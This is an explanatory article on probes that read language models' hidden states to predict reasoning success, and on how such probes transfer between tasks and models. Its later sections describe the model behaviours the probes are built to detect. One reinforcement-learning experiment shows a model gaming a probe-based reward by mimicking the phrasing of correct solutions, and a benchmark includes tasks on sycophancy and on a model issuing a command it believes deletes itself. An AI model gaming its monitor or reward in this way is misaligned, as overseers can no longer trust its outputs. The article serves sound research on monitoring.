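Suppose a model answers easy questions correctly 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and we run it once on each of 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard questions. A probe that detects only difficulty gives every easy question a 0.9 probability of success and every hard one 0.1. It correctly predicts 900 successes and 900 failures, so it is 90% accurate. Its AUROC is also 0.90, and its calibration error is zero.

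Suppose we run one of the easy questions ten times and one run fails. The probe has learned nothing that distinguishes one run from another, so it gives all ten a score of 0.9 and can't help us find the failure.

Bulut splits AUROC to show the problem. The success and the failure in each pair can come from one question or from two:

pooled AUROC = λ × same-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × different-question AUROC

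Here λ is the share of pairs that come from the same question. Most studies run each question once, which makes λ zero. Running each question several times doesn't help much if the score still pools all the pairs. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that about 99% of pairs in its data came from different questions. The paper tests scores based on a model's certainty about its tokens, but the same arithmetic applies to probes. One such score had an AUROC of 0.583 within questions, 0.801 between them, and 0.799 when all pairs were pooled.

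Bulut tested a probe both across problems and within individual problems, using a public collection of 256 runs by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on each of 128 MATH problems. He copied the method David had used to predict success after four tokens of reasoning. The AUROC pooled across problems was 0.849, close to David's 0.84. Within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures to score separately, the same probe's average AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527, and it stayed at chance at all ten positions up to token 512.

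A predictor that doesn't use the trace did far better on the pooled test. It scores each run by how often the model solved the same problem in its other attempts, and it reached 0.981. On 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions, where most problems had only one other attempt, it still reached 0.873, which is at least as high as many published probes score.

A probe trained across problems might miss a signal within them, so Bulut also subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training. The AUROC was still at chance after four tokens. It rose to 0.556 at token 32 and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Probes trained on one problem at a time detected a strong early signal in three of the 22 problems. In two of these, the failed runs were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had sometimes answered without reasoning.

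This is strong evidence that David's early result mostly reflects the question, but the two studies aren't an exact match. David used a different model, and among questions of similar difficulty, David's AUROC rose over the first 32 tokens, whereas Bulut's pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 by token 16. Bulut also recomputed the hidden states with a compressed version of the model, which matched the original tokens about 91% of the time.

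The finding may not apply to probes that read later in the trace. Zhang and colleagues' probes check answers the model has just written, and a single trace can contain both right and wrong answers. Bulut predicts that a same-question comparison would substantially shrink those results too, but did not test this.

If researchers have only one run per question, they can build a predictor from the question alone and check whether the probe improves on it. Bulut did this with two small models, using each problem's difficulty rating, topic and wording. This predictor had an AUROC of 0.83 on the test data. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85, but with only 33 test runs, the interval for the gain was −0.05 to +0.17. A probe on the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, would be a stronger baseline because it also includes any information about the question's difficulty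 that the model has already computed.

### An untrained model

Some of what a probe reads may come from the model's architecture rather than its training. A Transformer with random weights still gives different words different hidden states, and its attention layers still mix in earlier tokens. A probe on such a model might be able to estimate how often "wait" has appeared. In image recognition, for example, Alain and Bengio found that random layers made handwritten digits easier to classify.

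Researchers can feed the same traces to a copy of the model with random weights and train the same kind of probe on its activations. If this probe does as well as the original, the original's score is no evidence that the model learned to represent the label. Hewitt and Liang treat this baseline as complementary to control tasks, since it changes the model while control tasks change the labels. They also cite Zhang and Bowman (2018), who found a clearer difference between trained and random models when the probes had less training data, so it's worth comparing the two at several data sizes.

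A probe that reads only the difficulty of a question could easily pass the comparison with a random model, because a trained model probably represents difficulty much better than a random one does.

### Choosing the best layer afterwards

If there are too few questions to choose the layer on a separate set, a permutation test can show how easily chance alone could produce the best score. Researchers shuffle the labels among the traces, repeat the whole search, including the choice of layer, and record the best score. If 8 of 1,000 shuffled searches do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (8 + 1) / (1,000 + 1), or about 0.009. Shuffling the labels only for the winning layer would leave out the luck involved in choosing it.

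Bulut's probes for single problems show how much picking the best score can inflate a result. With shuffled labels, the average AUROC across the 22 problems ranged from 0.44 to 0.54, but the best of the 22 ranged from 0.53 to 0.76. A best score of 0.75 would therefore have been weak evidence. With the real labels, the best score was at least 0.82 at every position.

Researchers can also commit to a layer, a position and a measure of success before they see any results. Bulut did this for the comparison with the question-only predictor and evaluated on the test data once. Bulut reports the later attempts at other positions as exploratory.

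### Information the model may not use

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the hidden states contain the information, not that the model uses it. For example, a probe can probably detect that a word problem is about apples, although the model would give the same answer for pears. To find out whether the model uses some information, researchers have to change it in the hidden states and see what happens to the output.

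Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared probes with this kind of test. They changed one step of a correct chain of thought to make it wrong, deleted the steps after it, and measured the model's preference for the right answer. The margin is the right answer's score minus the score of its best rival, and their measure, NLDD, is the percentage by which the margin falls:

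NLDD = 100 × (original margin − margin after the change) / |original margin|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, NLDD is −50, which means the model prefers the right answer more strongly after the damage. Ye and colleagues also divide each margin by a constant meant to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out of this formula.

On PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems, they trained probes to predict whether the final answer would be true or false:

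| Model | Probe accuracy | NLDD |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 91.7% | 84.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.8% | 20.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91.7% | −52.5 |

The probes had nearly the same accuracy on all three models, but the effect of damaging the reasoning chain ranged from a large loss of confidence to a gain. Probe accuracy therefore doesn't show how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. The similar accuracies might also mean that the probes picked up a pattern in the problems themselves, and Ye and colleagues don't report a text baseline that could rule this out.

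Ye and colleagues give a more striking example from Dyck-n, a bracket-matching task. Probes on Gemma could read how many brackets were open with 82% accuracy, while the model got 0% of the answers right. They conclude that the model has the information but doesn't use it. But the probes may only have read back a number already in the text, because each step of the chain ends by stating the number of open brackets, and the probes read the hidden state at the end of the step. Knowing this number is also not enough to solve the task, which asks for the type of the next closing bracket. And since even guessing among a few types of bracket should get some answers right, a score of exactly 0% may point to a problem with the answer format.

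The decay in the title refers to the later part of the chain. Ye and colleagues looked for the step where a change has the largest effect and placed it 70–85% of the way through, after which further steps matter little or do harm. The peak varies more in their table, coming at step 5 or 6 of 8 on GSM8K, step 9 or 11 of 12 on Dyck-n, and step 11 or 16 of 16 on PrOntoQA. For two of the three models on PrOntoQA, the last step has the largest effect, so there is no decay after it. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that, because they delete the later steps, a small effect at step 7 could mean either that step 7 doesn't matter or that steps 1 to 6 were already enough.

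### Copying states into a run without reasoning

Mehrafarin and Konstas changed the hidden states instead of the text. They had labeled the states for their probes by copying each one into a prompt that asked for only the answer, across 25 tasks in arithmetic, logic, commonsense and language.

On average, 28% of the states from Qwen led to the right answer, compared with 17% for Llama. For Llama, the share ranged from 4% on a task about geometric shapes to 47% on true/false logic expressions. All but 350 of the 9,120 questions for Llama, and all but 192 for Qwen, had at least one state that worked. The probes' AUROC for predicting which states would work ranged across tasks from 0.71 to 0.92 for Llama and from 0.52 to 0.93 for Qwen.

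They then tried to build a better state than any single one from the chain. For each question, they averaged the states that had worked (c⁺) and those that had failed (c⁻), and combined them:

d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

Before the model began its direct answer, they rotated the last hidden state of the prompt to point along d, without changing its length. They did this once, at a single layer. This table gives the average accuracy over the 25 tasks:

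| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 77% |
| Rotation towards d | 85% | 86% |
| Rotation towards c⁺ | 80% | 82% |
| Rotation towards c⁻ | 9% | 16% |
| Rotation towards the task's average d | 46% | 50% |

With the rotation towards d, the models wrote an average of 19 tokens per question, compared with 197 for Llama and 245 for Qwen when they reasoned step by step. With the rotation, Llama also correctly answered 64% of the questions it had got wrong both with and without reasoning, and Qwen correctly answered 70% of the questions it had got wrong both ways.

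The comparison with chain of thought is unfair, though, because the rotation depends on the answer key. If the right answer to a question is "yes", the states that worked are the ones that made the model answer "yes", and their average will tend to do the same even if the model didn't know the answer. The task's average direction, which can't encode the answer to any one question, gave no improvement. Mehrafarin and Konstas also tried to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt alone, but accuracy didn't change.

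An answer key can't explain the arithmetic results so easily, because the model has to produce a number rather than choose between options. On GSM8K, the rotation raised Llama's accuracy from 9% to 86%, and the model wrote 39 tokens on average, usually a short calculation. The states may start the model on the right calculation without containing its result. The earlier GSM8K study supports this. Llama's answers were right 62.5% of the time when a copied state made it write out a full solution, compared with 10.8% when it gave only a final answer. Some states may work mainly because they override the instruction not to show steps.

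Mehrafarin and colleagues also tested how often the model would still answer correctly if the copied state were replaced with a random one. They took about 65,000 copies that had produced the right answer and replaced each copied state with a random vector of the same length. The answer was still right in 20.7% of cases. With vectors that partly resembled the original state (a cosine similarity of 0.5), it was right in 67.0%. So the content of the state matters greatly, but about a fifth of the successes would have occurred without it. This makes their finding that at least one state worked for over 99% of questions less impressive, since they had an average of more than 2,000 combinations of token and layer to try per question.

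### What steering can prove

Steering and copying can show that changing the hidden states is enough to change the output, but not that the model normally produces its answer that way. The copying experiments put a state from the middle of one run at the end of a different prompt, where the model would never have produced it. Pushing a model towards or away from a tool call can reverse its decision, but that doesn't show what the model would have relied on without the push.

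A hard enough push in any direction may disturb the model. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that rotating one state towards c⁺ gave 80% accuracy on Llama, but applying the same rotation at every token the model wrote reduced accuracy to 6% and made the output run almost to the length limit. If they had tried only the rotation at every token, they might have concluded that the direction was useless. A drop in performance is especially hard to interpret, since almost any damage to the model can cause one.

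Several controls make a steering result more convincing. Random vectors of the same size should have much less effect. The change to the activations should be no larger than the differences between ordinary runs, and its effect should grow steadily with its size. The model should also keep its other abilities.

To test whether the model needs the information, researchers can remove it from ordinary runs. If u is a direction of length 1, this removes the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

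h′ = h − (h·u)u

If removing direction u changes the model's behaviour much more than removing a random direction does, the model probably relies on something along u. If removing u changes nothing, the model may still hold the same information in another form.

A steering test also has to use the direction the probe reads. Researchers often steer along the difference between two average activations, while a linear probe reads along its weights, and these directions can differ widely. In the probes that Mehrafarin and Konstas trained, the angle between them was typically over 70 degrees. Because a probe's weights partly serve to cancel noise, steering along the difference in averages tests the probe's direction only indirectly.

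### Checks to look for in a probing paper

The evidence a paper needs depends on what it claims about the probe:

| Claim | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| It detects whether this run will succeed | A comparison of right and wrong runs of the same question, or a gain over a strong question-only predictor |
| It finds something the text doesn't show | A capable text reader given the same prefixes, and baselines for length and position |
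| The model learned to represent this | Control labels, and the same probe on a model with random weights |
| The signal is in a particular layer | A layer chosen on separate questions, or a permutation test of the whole search |
| The model uses the information | An intervention of ordinary size, compared with random directions, and ideally a removal test |

A paper making any of these claims should keep each question on one side of the train-test split and report the number of questions as well as the number of hidden states, along with the score from always guessing the most common label.

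## Does a probe keep working on new tasks, or after the model is trained further?

In the few studies so far, probes mostly still ranked cases accurately after their model was trained further, although keeping the old threshold sometimes produced many more false alarms. Applying a probe to a new task hurt its performance more. Training a model to raise the probe's score made the probe useless within a hundred steps.

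### Nine hard tasks

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published a benchmark on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. It tests methods that aim to learn more from a chain of thought than a reader can. The team looked for tasks on which GPT-5.2 did badly as a text monitor. All the tasks use Qwen3-32B except the second, which uses Gemma 3 27B, a chat model without a separate reasoning trace.

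| Task | What the method has to predict | Probes on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Whether the model will end its reasoning within 100 tokens | AUROC above 0.90 |
| Self-deletion | Whether the model, after repeated failure, will issue a command that it believes deletes it | Linear and sparse-autoencoder probes scored highest |
| Follow-up | Whether the trace will raise or lower the confidence the model later reports | Below chance |
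| Sycophancy | Whether the model agreed with the user because of the user's stated opinion | About chance |
| Hint | Whether the model relied on a hint attributed to a Stanford professor | Attention probe scored highest |
| Unusual answer | Whether the model rarely gives this answer to this question | About chance |
| Unusual length | Whether the trace is long or short for this question | Attention probe about level with strong monitors |
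| Indecision | How evenly the model's probability is spread over the answer options | Worse than always predicting the average |
| Compression | Which sentences to keep in a shortened trace | Not tested |

Ivanova and colleagues trained linear probes, attention probes and sparse-autoencoder probes. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a mix of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The sparse-autoencoder probe takes each feature's highest value in the text and applies a linear classifier to the features that correlate best with the label. For comparison, they trained a classifier on word frequencies and asked GPT-5.2 to judge the traces, with or without a few labelled examples.

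For each probe, they tried 50 combinations of training settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also tried 99 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99, chose the best on the same data, and froze it for all tests. Their main score for the yes/no tasks is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a test has 50 sycophantic traces and 50 sincere ones. A probe that flags 40 of the sycophantic traces and clears 35 of the sincere ones scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If all its outputs then rise, so that it flags all 50 sycophantic traces but clears only 5 sincere ones, it scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, even though it may rank the traces exactly as before. Flagging traces at random scores at most 0.25 on average. A score below that can mean either a bad threshold or a lack of information, so AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, is needed too.

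The stopping task gave the best results. One set of probes was trained on maths puzzles and another on a mix of chemistry, ethics, reading and logic questions, and both were tested on the same set of maths puzzles. All three kinds of probe trained on the mix had an AUROC above 0.90, although with only 58 test cases the standard error is around 0.04. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance, largely because in over 90% of cases it predicted that the reasoning would stop soon. The word-frequency classifier also clearly beat GPT-5.2, so at least part of the signal is in the text.

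The linear probe for sycophancy scored 0.81 on new moral dilemmas, close to the best monitor's 0.83. Probes and monitors both fell to about chance when the task changed to judging whether online comments were sarcastic. AUROC fell less, which means that much of the loss came from the classification threshold.

The sycophancy probes may have learned which dilemmas leave the model open to persuasion, rather than how to detect sycophancy, because all the labelled traces about a given dilemma have the same label. A baseline that used only the model's uncertainty about its answer had an AUROC of 0.83, competitive with the best methods. The stopping and self-deletion tests are more convincing because they include nearly equal numbers of positive and negative cases from each question.

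The hint task showed the opposite pattern. On familiar questions, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 and the attention probe scored 0.60. On questions about everyday physical tasks, the attention probe scored 0.67 and GPT-5.2 without examples dropped to 0.46. The traces for the physical tasks come from only 20 questions, so the probe's lead could easily be specific to them.

When predicting indecision, the attention probe had an R² of 0.42 on familiar questions and a median R² of −0.88 on four new datasets. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 is the score for always predicting the average. Ivanova and colleagues suspect the predictions were off in scale, since the model was almost always decided on one new dataset and often undecided on another. A rank correlation would show whether the probe still put the traces in the right order.

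Probes or the word-frequency classifier beat the monitors on six of the nine tasks. But the probes and classifier were trained on hundreds to tens of thousands of examples, while GPT-5.2 was given a handful at most.

### Very long inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from Google DeepMind, describes another kind of shift, from short prompts to long ones. The probes read prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of them only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, with a harmful request placed among large amounts of code.

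A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the harmful requests hidden in long prompts. A 20-token request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up only 1/45,000 of the average. An ordinary attention probe missed 88%. The researchers' preferred design takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute the signal. It missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts, but it still missed 42% of short attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story.

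The researchers chose thresholds on validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They also sent the prompts with intermediate probe scores, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash to check. This gave a lower error rate than the probe or Gemini alone, though with wide error bars. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The main tests changed the prompts and kept the model fixed, so they don't show whether a probe still works after Google updates the model.

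### Why a probe might survive further training

Further training starts from the model's existing weights. The hidden states keep the same number of entries, and if the weights change only a little, each entry still means roughly the same thing. The entries of two models trained separately from random weights don't correspond in this way.

Suppose further training changes the hidden state for some text from h to h + δ. A linear probe's score before the sigmoid then changes by

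w·(h + δ) − w·h = w·δ

Movement at right angles to the probe's weights therefore doesn't change its score. Suppose the toy probe, with w = (0.8, 0.5, −1.2), gives a hidden state a score of 0.6, or a probability of 0.65. Adding δ = (0.5, −0.8, 0) leaves the score unchanged, because 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. Adding δ = (1, 0, 0) raises the score to 1.4 and the probability to 0.80. If every hidden state shifts by this second δ, every score rises by 0.8, so the ranking stays the same but more cases pass the threshold. The ranking changes only if w·δ differs from case to case.

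Further training of the model can also make a probe less useful without changing the hidden state for any given text. If the model answers correctly more often, a probe calibrated on its earlier answers will tend to give probabilities that are too low. The model may also write longer traces, or use phrases that were not in the probe's training data.

### From a base model to a reasoning model

A base model is trained only to continue text, and developers train it further to make a chat or reasoning model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to the R1-Distill reasoning models that DeepSeek had made from the same bases. The probes' training data came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests use the same alarming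 words, such as "kill" in requests about killing a Python process and killing a person.

Tsatsos also measured how far the safety direction, from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, had rotated between the two models. The middle three columns give AUROC:

| Base model | Probe on base model | Same probe on reasoning model | Retrained probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
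| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The old probes did about as well on the reasoning models as on the base models. Retraining the probes would have improved performance by 0.006 to 0.033. Results on the developers' chat models were similar.

Simple geometry predicts that a 30° rotation causes only a small loss in AUROC. Let d′ be the distance between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the spread of scores within a class. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal spread, then AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a d′ of 1.81. A 30° rotation multiplies d′ by cos 30° ≈ 0.87, which gives 1.57 and an AUROC of about 0.87. The probes kept slightly more of the separation than this predicts, perhaps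 because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect their scores.

The threshold carried over less well. On a second set of prompts, which sound harmful but are benign, the probes wrongly flagged 29–42% on the base models and 38–68% on the reasoning models. AUROC on this set changed by at most 0.042, so the harmful prompts' scores must have risen roughly as much as the benign prompts' scores.

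These probes read the end of a prompt before the model had written anything, so the result may not extend to reasoning traces. Tsatsos also ran a preliminary test on models trained by reinforcement learning alone, and AUROC changed by at most 0.002. But those models' hidden states were almost identical to those of the original models, so the probes' inputs barely changed.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports similar results for truthfulness. The paper applied probes trained on the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version. On four sets of true and false statements, these probes ranged from 0.2 points less accurate to 4.7 points more accurate than probes trained on the chat version.

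### Where the probe reads

Further training may affect some token positions much more than others. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, showed German texts to six base models and their chat or reasoning versions, and asked whether a human or an AI had written each text. Probes on the tokens of the text lost an average of at most 0.15 in d′ at any depth when transferred between versions. At the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers, the average loss was 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers.

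A loss of 1.3 in d′ would lower a probe's AUROC from about 0.96 to 0.80 if its d′ started at 2.5. The small loss on the text itself is less certain than it looks, because most of those probes had perfect scores on two of the three collections, which can hide a moderate loss. But on the third collection, of short chat messages, the largest loss for any model was only 0.16.

In four of the six model families, even probes trained on the later version did worse at the answer position on at least one collection. In those cases, some of the information was either gone or no longer in a form that a linear probe could read. Laubrock's probes did not read reasoning traces, but this result suggests that, for such traces, a probe on the final token before the answer may need replacing sooner than one on earlier text.

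A frozen probe can also measure what training has changed. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits a probe on an unmodified model and applies it to fine-tuned versions to track changes in their beliefs. If the probe's output changes, the model's belief may have changed, or the model may now represent the same belief differently. Training a new probe on the fine-tuned model would help distinguish the two.

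### Across reinforcement learning

The most direct test on reasoning traces is *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project on very small models. It used Qwen2.5-0.5B and repeated some experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter version. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target, and a program can check every answer exactly.

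A model that had learned by imitating worked solutions went through 100 steps of reinforcement learning, with the checker's verdict as the reward. Its accuracy on a small test rose from 28.6% to 53.5%. A linear probe trained on the model before these steps had an AUROC of 0.912 for predicting whether its next answer would be right, and a new probe trained afterwards reached 0.982. The old probe, applied unchanged to the later model, scored 0.953.

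These probes read the marker that ends the reasoning, when the model has usually finished working out its equation. At random tokens within the reasoning, AUROC was only 0.562 both before and after reinforcement learning. The 0.982 is therefore a good result for checking finished work, but little evidence that the probes can predict success partway through. Problem difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason for the high score, since the average AUROC within individual problems was 0.927.

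When Yeung and Ramaswamy sampled 16 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest probe score, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%. On the larger model, the gain was 8.6 points. Selecting with the older probe reduced the gain on the smaller model by 1.8 points.

### Training against the probe

Yeung and Ramaswamy also used the probe's score as the reward in place of the checker's verdict. They did this once from the model that had already had reinforcement learning and once from the earlier model. Each run lasted 100 steps, and the figures are averages during training:

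| Starting model | Probe score, start → end | Checker score, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| After reinforcement learning | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.57 → 0.32 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.47 → 0.99 | 0.30 → 0.17 |

The model learned to imitate the style of correct solutions. In the probe's training data, correct solutions tended to contain phrases such as "step by step" and "let me". After the second run, every solution contained at least three of seven such features, compared with 15% of solutions from the model trained with the checker. One solution combined 62, 58, 89 and 68 as (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84, although the target was 25.

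They also report that the probe's direction began to influence the model's answers. After the first run, accuracy was 8.3 points higher with steering along this direction than with steering in a random one. This is weak evidence, because the test used only 97 solutions and the standard error is about 6 points. Most of the gap arose because steering in the random direction lowered accuracy. Steering along the probe's direction raised it by less than 2 points over no steering.

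Giving the probe a smaller role avoided the collapse. One version multiplied the probe's score by the checker's, so a wrong answer could earn at most a tenth of the full reward. Another used the probe to choose which four of eight solutions the model learned from, but still based their rewards on the checker's result. Neither clearly improved accuracy, and both need an exact checker, which doesn't exist for many of the tasks where a developer would most want to use a probe as the reward.

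### Repairing a probe with a few labels

A developer whose probe starts giving bad results needs to know whether the ranking or only the threshold has failed. With some labelled cases from the new task or model, AUROC can answer this. If the ranking is still good, it is enough to adjust the scores:

new probability = sigmoid(a·s + c)

Here s is the old score before the sigmoid, and the developer fits a and c to the new labels. In the toy example where every score rose by 0.8, a = 1 and c = −0.8 would restore the old probabilities. As long as a is positive, the order of the cases stays the same, so fitting a and c can't improve AUROC.

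| What has happened | AUROC | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| All scores rose or fell together | Unchanged | A new threshold, or a new c |
| Scores became more or less extreme | Unchanged | New a and c |
| The ranking is worse, but a retrained probe works | Lower | New probe weights, usually from many more labels |
| A retrained probe does badly too | Lower | Another layer, position or kind of probe, if any works |

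A few dozen labels may be enough to correct a large shift, but setting a strict limit on false alarms requires more labels. Suppose a developer collects 100 harmless cases and sets the threshold so that five of them exceed it. The estimated false alarm rate is 5%, with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. With 1,000 cases at the same rate, the standard error is 0.7 points. The cases should come from different questions.

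The labeled examples also need to resemble the cases the probe will meet. A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19–34% of the harmful prompts in the second set. Ivanova and colleagues chose thresholds for the self-deletion task using 32 or 52 conversations. They found that several methods had similar AUROCs but very different g-mean² scores, and they attribute the difference to poor threshold tuning.

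It is less clear whether a few labels can fix a probe's ranking. Boppana and colleagues trained their MMLU-Redux probes further on 19 GPQA questions and gained almost nothing. But they report this only for a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the best rate for the original probe, so the extra training may have barely changed the probe's weights.

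## How could a probe trained on one model be used on another?

Researchers can train a new probe on the second model, train one on the second model's hidden states as it reads the first model's traces, or translate the second model's hidden states into a form that works with the original probe. Translation has worked fairly well between unrelated models for properties of a text, such as whether a statement is true. It is harder for a model's own progress through a trace, because two models can read the same words and be on course to give different answers.

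### Three ways to carry a probe over

Suppose a developer has a probe on model A that estimates whether A's traces will end in a correct answer, and wants a similar probe for model B.

The most direct solution is to retrain the probe. The developer repeats the whole procedure on B and gets new weights, so only the method carries over. Zhang and colleagues did this for each of their six models. If the new probe works, B's hidden states also contain the information, in a form that this kind of probe can read. But the two sets of weights may have nothing in common, so this doesn't show that A and B represent the information in the same way.

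A second-reader probe keeps A's traces and labels but uses the hidden states of B, which reads the traces as ordinary text. This could work even when A is closed, as long as its developer releases the full chain of thought. If the probe succeeds, the text contains enough information for B to help predict how A's run will end, but that doesn't show that A had computed the same thing. For example, if B is much better at mathematics than A, B's hidden states may reflect an error that A's do not.

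A mapped probe keeps the weights trained on A. The developer runs the same texts through both models, uses the hidden states to fit a translation from B's states to A's, and applies the probe to B's translated states. If the probe works, that is evidence that A and B represent the information along corresponding directions, which neither of the other methods can show.

| | Retrained | Second-reader | Mapped |
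|---|---|---|---|
| Traces it reads | B's | A's | B's |
| Labels for training | New ones for B | A's existing ones | None |
| Hidden states for setting it up | B's | B's, on A's traces | Both models', on shared text |
| Probe weights | New | New | A's, translated |

A mapped probe is attractive when labels are expensive, although the developer still needs some labels from B to check that it works.

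### Why the weights can't simply be copied

A linear probe on the smaller gpt-oss model has 2,880 weights, but Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries per hidden state, so 1,216 of them would have no weight. The number of layers also varies. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 and Llama-3.2-1B has 16, so a probe trained on layer 20 of the first has no obvious matching layer in the second. Tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, differ too. One model may split "backtracking" into two tokens and another into three, so token 500 can fall at different places in the same trace. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking hidden states from both models at the end of the same sentence or paragraph.

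Even when all the sizes match, the entries of the two models' hidden states may not correspond. Training adjusts a model to predict text well, and many internal arrangements predict it equally well. For example, we could rotate every hidden state in a model and change each layer's weights to compensate. The output would stay the same, apart from details of how the model rescales its hidden states. Two models that start from different random weights can therefore store the same information along different axes.

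A 90-degree rotation in two dimensions shows how this affects a probe. In model A, the first entry of the hidden state carries the label, so the probe on A has weights (1, 0). Model B holds the same states rotated anticlockwise, so (x, y) in A becomes (−y, x) in B.

| Label | State in A | A's probe on A | State in B | A's probe on B | Weights (0, 1) on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1) | 2 | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 |
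| True | (2, −1) | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| False | (−2, 1) | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 | −2 |
| False | (−2, −1) | −2 | (1, −2) | 1 | −2 |

The copied probe gives true and false cases the same scores, so its AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5. B hasn't lost any information, and a probe with weights (0, 1) separates the cases perfectly.

Smaller rotations harm a copied probe less. The 30–35° rotations that Tsatsos measured between base models and their reasoning versions left AUROC almost unchanged. But in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation typically turns a direction by about 89° (a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016), so a copied probe would probably be close to useless.

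The scale of the hidden states can also differ between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared three models at layers a little before the middle of the network. The hidden states had a typical length of about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B.

### Copying between close relatives

Copying can still work between models with a common ancestor. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) made a steering vector to reduce needless reflection in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, then used it unchanged on two other models with the same architecture.

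They started from 541 paragraphs that contained words such as "wait" or "verify", and regenerated the text ten times from just before each one. In 54% of cases, the model never reflected or changed course at that point again. It did so at least eight times out of ten in only 36 cases. This is a warning for anyone who labels steps by keyword, since most of the labels would mark something the model did by chance. Zhuang and colleagues averaged the hidden states from the 36 stable cases, subtracted the average for ordinary paragraphs, and removed directions associated with the content of the questions. Steering away from the result gave these accuracies on 500 MATH test questions:

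| Model | No steering | Vector from all keyword matches | Vector from stable matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (source) | 60.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 72.6% | 75.2% | 81.2% |

The vector clearly kept its effect. However, both other models are further-trained versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so this is more like reusing a probe after further training than moving it to a new model. Zhuang and colleagues leave open whether the vector would work on more distant families. Part of the gain may also come from finishing within the token limit, which they set at 4,096 per run. With a limit of 1,024, the unsteered source model scored only 18.2%, so it clearly misses many answers when it runs out of tokens. They moved only the steering vector, not the probe they trained to recognise reflection.

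### The mathematics of a mapped probe

Let h_A and h_B be the hidden states of the two models at the same point in the same text. Suppose a matrix M and a constant vector c translate B's states into A's space:

h_A ≈ M h_B + c

M has one row for each entry of A's state and one column for each entry of B's. Putting the translated state into A's probe gives

w·h_A + b ≈ w·(M h_B + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·h_B + (w·c + b)

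The last step works because w·(M h_B) equals (Mᵀw)·h_B, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. Both are the same sum, in which each entry of M appears once, multiplied by one entry of w and one of h_B. The mapped probe is therefore an ordinary linear probe on B, with weights Mᵀw and a new constant. It has the right number of weights for B even if the models differ in size.

In the rotation example, the translation from B to A sends (x, y) to (y, −x), so the rows of M are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and those of Mᵀ are (0, −1) and (1, 0). Multiplying Mᵀ by the old weights (1, 0) gives (0, 1), the weights that worked on B.

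An attention probe can be transferred in the same way. Its query becomes Mᵀθ_q and its value vector becomes Mᵀθ_v. The constant θ_q·c changes every token's query score equally, so it doesn't affect the attention weights, while θ_v·c shifts the final score. But if the new model splits words into more tokens, the probe may count the same word more times.

A steering vector is a change in A's hidden state, so translating it requires the map in the other direction, from A to B. If h_B ≈ N h_A + e, adding δ to A's state changes the translated state by Nδ.

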